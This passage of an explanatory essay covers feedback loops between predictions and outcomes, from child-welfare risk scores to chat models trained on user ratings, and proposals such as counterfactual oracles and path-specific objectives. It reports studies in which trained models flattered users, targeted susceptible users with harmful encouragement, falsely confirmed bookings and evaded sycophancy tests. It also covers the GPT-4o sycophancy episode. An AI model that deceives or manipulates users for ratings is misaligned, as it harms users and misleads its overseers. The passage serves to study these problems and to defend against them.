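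The features that predict an outcome may not cause it. In an example that Barabas and colleagues take from Prins and Reich, intensive policing increases both rearrests and resentment of the police. Resentment therefore predicts rearrest, but a programme that reduced resentment would not reduce rearrests while the intensive policing continued. Barabas and colleagues want researchers to test interventions in randomised trials where possible, and to use machine learning to suggest what to test.

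The usual reply is that agencies still have to decide who gets a limited resource. Allegheny screened in about 45% of the calls that De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed, both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as its staff can handle. If a trial showed that investigations help on average, a worker still would not know from that result which calls to investigate.

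This reply justifies ranking families, but not necessarily by risk. In the three-family example, ranking by benefit prevented 50% more re-referrals than ranking by untreated risk. But benefit is harder to estimate, because a model needs reliable outcomes both with and without the intervention for every kind of family.

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomised trials, on subjects from job training to class sizes, to compare choosing people by their risk without intervention with choosing them by estimated benefit. None of the trials concerned child welfare. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but benefits varied widely for reasons that risk did not explain. Choosing people by estimated benefit worked substantially better when the estimates were accurate, even for a policymaker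 who particularly wanted to help the worst-off. But the researchers got such accurate estimates only by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance, because the data in most of the trials were not good enough otherwise. Risk without intervention is therefore a reasonable second choice where nobody can estimate benefit well.

Workers may be able to judge for themselves which children would benefit from an investigation. The Colorado trial covered 4,681 children and randomized whether workers could see a score for each family. The score predicted removal to foster care, not the risk a child would face without intervention. When workers could see it, injury admissions fell by 21%, though this was only weakly significant (p = 0.068), and a broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Yet workers who could see the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring children.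 Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered what another investigation would add, since the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

The trial also gives some evidence against requiring workers to investigate every child with a high score. Among children with the top score whom workers chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Forcing workers to investigate the children they passed over after seeing the score would probably have prevented little further harm, and it would have removed the cases needed to model risk without intervention.

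## Chat models trained on the approval of users they influence

A child-welfare worker who sees a high risk score still decides what to do about it, but a chat model's answer goes directly to the user. The answer can change what the user believes or does, and the same user may then rate it. If the developer trains the next version on those ratings, the training labels come from people the previous version influenced.

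A chat model writes replies to messages. Developers first train it on large amounts of text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Developers can also use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

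| With a risk score | With a chat model |
|---|---|
| The score | The reply |
| The intervention's effect on the person | The user's reaction, such as a change of belief, mood or plans |
| The label, such as rearrest | The user's rating |
| Refitting on new records | Another round of training on ratings |

### Influence by accident and influence that earns a reward

Developers train a chat model to get higher approval ratings from users, whereas they fit a risk score to match recorded outcomes. Refitting a risk score can change later outcomes, but only by accident.

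Suppose users ask for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply gets a thumbs-up from 50% of them and a flattering one from 70%, partly because the flattery convinces some users that the plan is good. A model that only predicts ratings will learn these two percentages, but reinforcement learning uses the same ratings to make flattering replies more common. It rewards the full 20-point difference, whether users found the flattering reply more helpful or it changed their minds about the plan.

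Reinforcement learning on live ratings is therefore closer to a search for the performatively optimal model than to ordinary retraining, which settles on a stable one. It samples different replies and reinforces those followed by higher ratings, so it can raise ratings by influencing the users who give them.

The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of model are trained for different objectives. Steering improves a risk score's accuracy by making outcomes easier to predict, whether they get better or worse. For a chat model trained on ratings, steering improves performance on the training objective only if it raises the ratings.

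Reinforcement learning doesn't always find the optimum, either. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies systems whose way of choosing actions changes the rewards those actions earn. Its simplest example can be retold with a chat model that chooses between praise and criticism. If a share θ of the model's replies are praise, praise earns a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and criticism earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, because users tire of compliments and come to value criticism.

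The average reward is highest, at 0.525, when a quarter of replies are praise. But criticism then earns 0.55 and praise only 0.45, so a developer who treats these rewards as fixed will switch to criticism alone. This choice is stable, but it lowers the average reward to 0.5.

How far training can reward influence therefore depends on when developers collect the ratings. If they fit a reward model to old comparisons and hold it fixed, training can exploit whatever pleased past raters but can't find new ways to affect users until developers collect new ratings. If they train on live ratings, training can reward any effect that occurs before the user rates the reply. It doesn't reward a reply for making users more dependent over several months, so influence of this kind would still be accidental.

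### How a change in training can expose a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that accidental influence can become rewarded even if the performance measure doesn't change. They say an incentive is present if a system could improve its results by changing its own data, and call that incentive hidden if the training method would not lead the system to do so more often than chance.

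In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. The researchers set the program to count only the current reward, so it should defect. It did so when trained with a standard method.

They then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that had cooperated in the previous round started the next one with an advantage, so it was less likely to be replaced. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each copy still learned only from its current reward. With Q-learning, another common method, three of five runs ended up mostly cooperating even without this selection step.

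The same selection step had a similar effect in a simulated news service. It improved predictions of what users would click, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The simulation was built so that articles affect readers, so it can't show how strongly a real news feed affects them.

If a company tests new versions of a chat model on some of its users and releases the versions they rate highly, this selection could favour versions that influence users, even if the training itself never rewarded influence.

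### Experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a chat model on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative ratings. In each round, the researchers trained the model on its latest conversations, then used the new version to produce the next set.

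| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | The model encouraged it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | The model falsely confirmed bookings or discouraged users from booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good short-term experience after trying it | The model left out the drawbacks, and more users tried it |
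| Political questions | Agreement with their views | The model agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, but not all of them involved changing the rater. In the therapy and political settings, the model agreed with simulated users who already wanted agreement. In the booking setting, it hid a failure, much as a police force can lower its crime figures by leaving crimes unrecorded. The advice setting was the only one in which the model raised its later ratings by changing what users did, and Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

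In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from the background information it received about them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the highest reward, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%.

Average ratings would hardly reveal such targeting. If it raised approval among the susceptible 2% of users from 40% to 90%, overall approval would rise by just one percentage point. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language also failed to detect it. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original.

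The researchers tried two main fixes. First, they mixed in examples of safe behaviour, as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it could have given false reassurance. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped giving false confirmations and discouraged users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

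These experiments show that a fairly simple training method can find and exploit flaws in ratings. They can't show how common those flaws are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined how the simulated users rated replies. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which Wen and others used real people and found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead the people who judge its answers to factual and coding questions. Those evaluators weren't users seeking help with their own lives.

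### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About five months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update was rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

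By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

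A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 0.2 points, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.3. If ratings have a weight w and the main reward has a weight 1 − w, the flattering reply's overall advantage is

0.3w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.2.

This is negative when w is below 0.4 and positive when w is above 0.4. If the weight on ratings rises from 0.3 to 0.35, training still favours the candid reply, but at 0.45 it favours the flattering one. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

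OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given the simpler explanation that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. That report describes training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the second describes the ratings as an additional reward new in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but neither report explains this.

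Several checks before the launch failed to stop it:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response.

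The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it used some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judged A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If flattery raises ratings during training, it will probably raise them in the test too. A hospital has a similar problem when it checks a mortality score against deaths that the score helped cause.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and allow behaviour problems to block a release, even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some volunteers try new versions early. OpenAI did not say in either report that it would stop training on users' ratings.

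OpenAI also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This could penalise flattery that users later regret. But it would let training reward slower kinds of influence, such as growing dependence on the model, if dependent users say they are satisfied.

The episode is the clearest public example of users' ratings helping to make a widely used model more sycophantic. But it was not a controlled experiment, and OpenAI did not publish results for the thumbs-up reward alone. It covers only one round of training, because the company withdrew the model within days. According to the reports, ratings favoured agreeable replies, but this is not evidence that the model had learned to get better ratings by changing users' minds.

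### What experiments with real users have added

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophantic replies affect users and the ratings they give, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chat model that the researchers had set up either to endorse the user's actions or not to.

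| After the conversation | Sycophantic model compared with the other model |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the replies' quality | About 9% higher |
| Intention to use the model again | 13% higher |

The same replies therefore changed people's judgement and earned better ratings. This is evidence from real users for two steps of the loop, which Williams and colleagues could only simulate. But the study doesn't show that people gave better ratings because their judgement had changed. They may enjoy agreement, and might have rated the replies highly even if the replies hadn't changed their minds.

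This distinction affects what developers need to fix. If users like agreement for its own sake, their ratings are a poor proxy for good advice even before the model influences anyone. But if a reply gets a better rating because it changed the user's view of the conflict, the model has helped produce the label it is trained on.

The researchers also had no neutral version to compare with the ones that endorsed or disapproved of users' actions, because users often took neutral replies as support.

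Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings they collected. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse that missing step. They start from the standard goal of RLHF, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution gives each reply y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z.

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving that reply, r(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the training, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

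Suppose the original model agrees with 30% of users who hold a false belief and corrects the rest. Each agreement earns a reward of 0.7, and each correction earns 0.5.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

With weak training, the direction of the change depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. If the rewards in this example were reversed, training with β = 10 would reduce agreement from 30% to about 5%. The size of the change also depends on the original model. If it agreed with false beliefs 1% of the time, the same training with the original rewards would raise agreement to only about 7%.

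Stronger training can shift a model from correcting users to agreeing with them. Even if corrections earn higher rewards on average, the model can end up producing mostly the few agreeable replies that earn extremely high rewards. A developer who compares only average rewards could therefore miss this risk.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the higher reward for agreement to biased preferences among the people who compare replies. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would prevent training from increasing it. They explain how training amplifies a preference for agreement, but they treat that preference as fixed, so their theory doesn't cover the further feedback that would arise if each new model changed what users prefer.

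Evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the more modest part of the 2024 warning, that people reward agreement and that training on their ratings can make a model agree more. No published experiment appears to have trained a chat model on real users' ratings over many rounds to test whether it learns to target the most susceptible people.

### Training on a model's own text

A chat model can also affect its successors even when nobody rates it, because people publish text it wrote and developers may later train new models on that text. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat this as a variant of retraining. The main worry is model collapse, in which later models lose important parts of the variety in human writing.

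The danger is greatest when generated text replaces human text. Suppose an expression appears in 1% of human sentences, and each new model trains on only 100 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 will contain the expression. If none do, the expression disappears permanently, because later models have no examples to relearn it from. If developers instead add the generated sentences to the human ones, the original examples remain in the data.

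Adding text also limits the build-up of random errors. Suppose each model estimates an average, such as sentence length, and each round supplies the same number of new sentences. Let v be the variance of the sampling error from one round. If every model trains only on its predecessor's text, the errors accumulate, and the variance after k rounds is kv. If every model trains on all the text so far, the new error in round k counts for only 1/k of the total, so the variance is

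v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²).

After ten rounds this is about 1.55v, compared with 10v under replacement, and it never exceeds 1.65v. Real language models are far more complicated, but the example shows why keeping the human text matters even when it becomes a small part of the data.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the collapse of language models as hypothetical. They cite a proof by Bertrand and others that retraining generative models on their own output converges if the share of generated data is small enough. How close a commercial model comes to collapse depends on the mix of text in its training data, which outsiders usually can't check.

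People also choose which generated text to publish, and they probably keep the replies they like. A developer who trains on this text rewards whatever people approved of, even without collecting ratings. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues tried a related method, expert iteration, which repeatedly retrains a model on its own most successful replies. The results were similar to their main method's, so refitting can also reward influence if people's approval determines which text goes into the data.

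## Proposals for removing the incentive to influence the label

AI safety researchers have proposed ways to train a system so that it gains nothing by influencing its own labels. Much of this work concerns oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. If developers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts, training can favour forecasts that come true because people read them.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

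Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody sees. A random draw determines whether each answer stays hidden. The user reads most answers, and the system's reward for these is zero whatever happens next. For the few that stay hidden, an automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy.

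Let e be the chance that an answer stays hidden, q the forecast, and p the chance of the event when nobody has read the forecast. With squared error, the expected penalty is

e · [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] + (1 − e) · 0.

A hidden forecast can't affect the event, so p is the same for every q. The penalty is therefore smallest when q = p, however small e is.

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening if nobody reads the forecast, but happens with exactly the forecast probability if people do read it. Under ordinary squared error, a forecast of 100% has no penalty because it makes the event certain. If the system is scored only on the 1% of forecasts that stay hidden, the expected penalty is 0.0070 for a forecast of 100% and 0.0021 for a forecast of 30%.

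The main drawback is the loss of training labels. With a 1% chance of hiding each answer, 10,000 answers yield about 100 usable labels. If the event happens 10% of the time, about 10 of those labels will be positive, and an estimate of the overall rate will have a standard error of 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if all 10,000 labels were usable. Hiding 10% of answers would provide 1,000 labels but leave 1,000 users without an answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's planning model. Every user then gets an answer, but the forecasts depend on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

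The design also limits what people can ask. An automatic process must be able to measure the outcome, and the system must have no way to tamper with it. A question about whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Users also can't put the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The design doesn't suit a chat model trained on approval, since users can't rate a reply they haven't seen.

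Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the forecast "describes the wrong world", because it describes a world where nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment illustrates the problem. They trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 received a forecast of 6, and made 7.8 once people read it. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

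How serious this objection is depends on how the forecast is used. A hospital planning how many beds it needs has to know how many patients will arrive after its doctors have acted on the patients' risk scores. A doctor deciding whether to give a patient extra care needs to know what would happen without it, so the objection doesn't apply to that decision.

### Scoring rules for forecasts that people read

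Another approach still scores published forecasts but changes the scoring formula. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied reports that do affect the outcome. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once people have read it.

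In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is q, the chance of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The table applies squared error to this formula.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
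| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | **0.054** |

Three forecasts are self-consistent, but a forecast of 100% scores best, although it is inaccurate. It also nearly guarantees a run. This is steering, as in the coin example, where the optimal model's forecast was also exaggerated.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper scoring rule (one that gives the true belief a better score than any other report) can reward inaccurate reports in some situations, even if people respond weakly and only one forecast is self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the report that scores best is almost never self-consistent, because a small exaggeration reduces accuracy only slightly and can make the outcome easier to predict.

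The size of the resulting error depends on the scoring rule. Let G(q) be the expected score for a forecast of q that is exactly right. A proper rule for a yes-or-no event then gives a forecast of q an expected score of

G(q) + G′(q) · (f(q) − q).

At the best forecast, unless it is 0% or 100%, the slope of this expression is zero. Setting it to zero gives

|q − f(q)| = |f′(q)| · |G′(q)| / G″(q).

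The error therefore grows with the strength of people's response, f′, and the steepness of the score, G′. It shrinks as the curvature, G″, increases, because misreporting then lowers the expected score more. For squared error, the last fraction is |q − ½|. If the actual chance moves by at most L points for each point the forecast moves, the error is at most L · |q − ½|. In the coin example, L is 0.2 and the optimal forecast is 83.3%, so the error can be at most 6.7 points. The true chance is 76.7%, so the error equals this limit.

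Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential rule can make the error arbitrarily small for yes-or-no events. If G′(q) = e^(Kq), the fraction is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. But accuracy then matters far more at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error below 1 point in the coin example, K must be 20, and the rule then penalizes a small mistake 28 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. In the bank example, where people respond more strongly, the ratio is about a billion. The researchers prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this drawback, and that a system trained with one may predict poorly where the penalties are small. The developer must also know an upper limit on L.

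For events with three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The researchers simulated squared error with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, and found that errors of more than 5–10% were common.

The strongest objection is that an accurate forecast can still be harmful. With the exponential rule above, the highest-scoring forecast in the bank example is close to 90%, because the rule gives higher scores to accurate forecasts of higher probabilities. A developer could reverse the rule so that it favours the 10% forecast, but would have to know in advance which outcome is better.

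Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest scoring only the gap between the forecast and the actual chance, so that a more predictable outcome earns nothing. This requires an unbiased estimate of the gap. Two people with the same forecast q and the same chance p show how that is possible. If their outcomes Y₁ and Y₂ are independent, then

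average of (q − Y₁)(q − Y₂) = (q − p)².

This formula no longer includes the uncertainty term p(1 − p), which rewarded steering. An agency that scores thousands of similar people could use it, but a newspaper could not, because it can't observe the same bank twice. In the bank example, the formula would also give forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% the same perfect score, so it would not favour the harmless forecast.

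Boeken and colleagues also consider forecasts that state the chance of the outcome under each possible action. In their example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. Neither forecast is correct, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever policymakers do.

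A forecaster can still gain by influencing which action people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example with two projects, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. Under a logarithmic rule, if the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the first project and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first project a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each relative to the others. Choosing the more predictable project then helps all of them equally, so none gains an advantage. In a toy environment, training this way prevented manipulation and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

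### Leaving out the path through the user

Path-specific objectives let a system learn from people who have read its output. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by drawing the causal paths from an action to its reward. For a chat model giving its opinion of a business plan, two of them are

reply → user's view of the plan → rating

reply → rating, through qualities such as clarity and tone.

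Ordinary training rewards a reply for its effect along both paths. A path-specific objective leaves out the first by calculating the rating as if the user's view were what it would have been after some default reply. Write a for the actual reply, d for the default reply, Z(a) for the user's view after reply a, and U for the rating. Training then maximizes the average of

U(a, Z(d)) instead of U(a, Z(a)).

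In the earlier example, 50% of users gave a thumbs-up to a candid reply and 70% to a flattering one. The invented figures below break down those ratings by what users thought of the plan afterwards. If users had received a neutral default reply, 30% would have thought the plan was good.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users who think the plan is good after the reply | 20% | 80% |
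| Thumbs-up from users who think it good | 30% | 80% |
| Thumbs-up from users who think it weak | 55% | 30% |
| Ordinary rating | 50% | **70%** |
| Rating with views held at the default | **47.5%** | 45% |

The last row uses the default 30% for both replies. For the flattering reply, that gives 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%. The flattering reply no longer gets credit for changing users' minds, so training slightly favours the candid reply.

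But flattery would still earn the higher reward if more than a third of users would have thought the plan was good after the default reply, because users who already like a plan enjoy hearing it praised. A path-specific objective removes the reward for changing a user's view but still rewards agreeing with it.

To use this objective, a developer has to know or decide several things:

- which parts of the user's state the system should have no incentive to change, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision
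- how the reply, the user's state and the rating affect one another
- what the user's state is, although beliefs are hard to observe
- what the default reply is, and what the user's state would have been after it.

The last of these is difficult because no user reads the flattering reply while holding the view they would have had after reading the neutral one. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can identify such effects over a single step but not over several, so estimating them over a long conversation requires further assumptions or a simulator. As an approximation, they suggest that a developer could simulate a trusted default system, use a rule for how people's views normally change, or assume that views stay as they were at the start.

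A fixed reward model will have learned to reward influence if replies had already changed raters' views when they gave their ratings. Training on it is then not the same as the last option, though it may look similar.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three approximations in the simulated news service described earlier, where population-based training made users' interests change faster. They left out the path through users' interests but kept the path through users' loyalty to the service. Interests then changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time.

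But users' interests still changed, and changed somewhat even when the service recommended articles at random. In the simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see, so accurate recommendations change their interests whether or not training rewards the change. The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is fairly harmless, a condition the researchers call stability and consider hard to prove. They give the example of a user who would be radicalized by the articles they find most interesting.

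### What risk scoring already has

The counterfactual oracle closely matches methods already proposed for risk scores. Its hidden answers serve the same purpose as a hospital's hold-out set, but the oracle still calculates an answer for each hidden case, so developers can use these cases to test the current model as well as train the next one. The oracle forecasts a form of untreated risk, and hiding an answer has much the same drawback as holding out a patient.

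Forecasts for each possible action also include untreated risk, alongside the risk under treatment. None of the cases described earlier used anything like the special scoring rules, and ordinary refitting has little need for them because it treats each set of records as fixed. They would matter if a hospital tried several versions of a mortality score and kept the one that was most accurate in use, because this could favor a version that made deaths easier to predict.

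Path-specific objectives have only a partial counterpart in the earlier cases. If a score affects the outcome only through an intervention, leaving out that path means predicting untreated risk. A path-specific method could also leave out one effect of an intervention and keep another, which none of the earlier cases did. In the parole example, closer supervision cut offending to 36%, but recorded reoffending rose because officers detected a larger share of offences. Holding detection at its original 50% gives a recorded rate of 36% × 50% = 18%, down from 20%, which matches the actual one-tenth fall in offending. An agency would need to know the detection rates to calculate this, and arrest records do not contain them.

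### Attempts to build a disinterested predictor

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of the three proposals on a language model. The closest work is the Scientist AI, a design from the research organization LawZero for a system that estimates probabilities without preferring any outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to train the system on a fixed dataset, with no reward based on what happens after people use its predictions. It also bars developers from choosing between versions by comparing their accuracy after release.

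*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers ask during training how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. In the bank example, asking this for many possible forecasts would reproduce the table above. A separate program would then choose among the self-consistent forecasts using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer one. If no forecast is self-consistent, the program could choose one that is close to self-consistent.

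Heitzig would remove this choice by having the system report a range. In simple cases, one end of the range is the chance of the event without a forecast, and the other is the self-consistent value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the bank had a 20% chance of a run without a forecast, and repeated forecasting would bring that down to 10%, the system would report 10% to 20%.

The Scientist AI is still mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical safety argument that depends on several untested assumptions. They list requirements for preparing the training data but do not give a finished method. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the system is under way, but that getting accurate answers to the "if you gave this answer" questions is still an open problem.

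The design would also leave some feedback in place. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to train a later version on data that includes the observed consequences of an earlier version's predictions. Training would not reward either version for causing those outcomes, but the later version would still learn from labels that the earlier one had affected. Separating that effect from the underlying risk would require data on the predictions people saw and how they responded.
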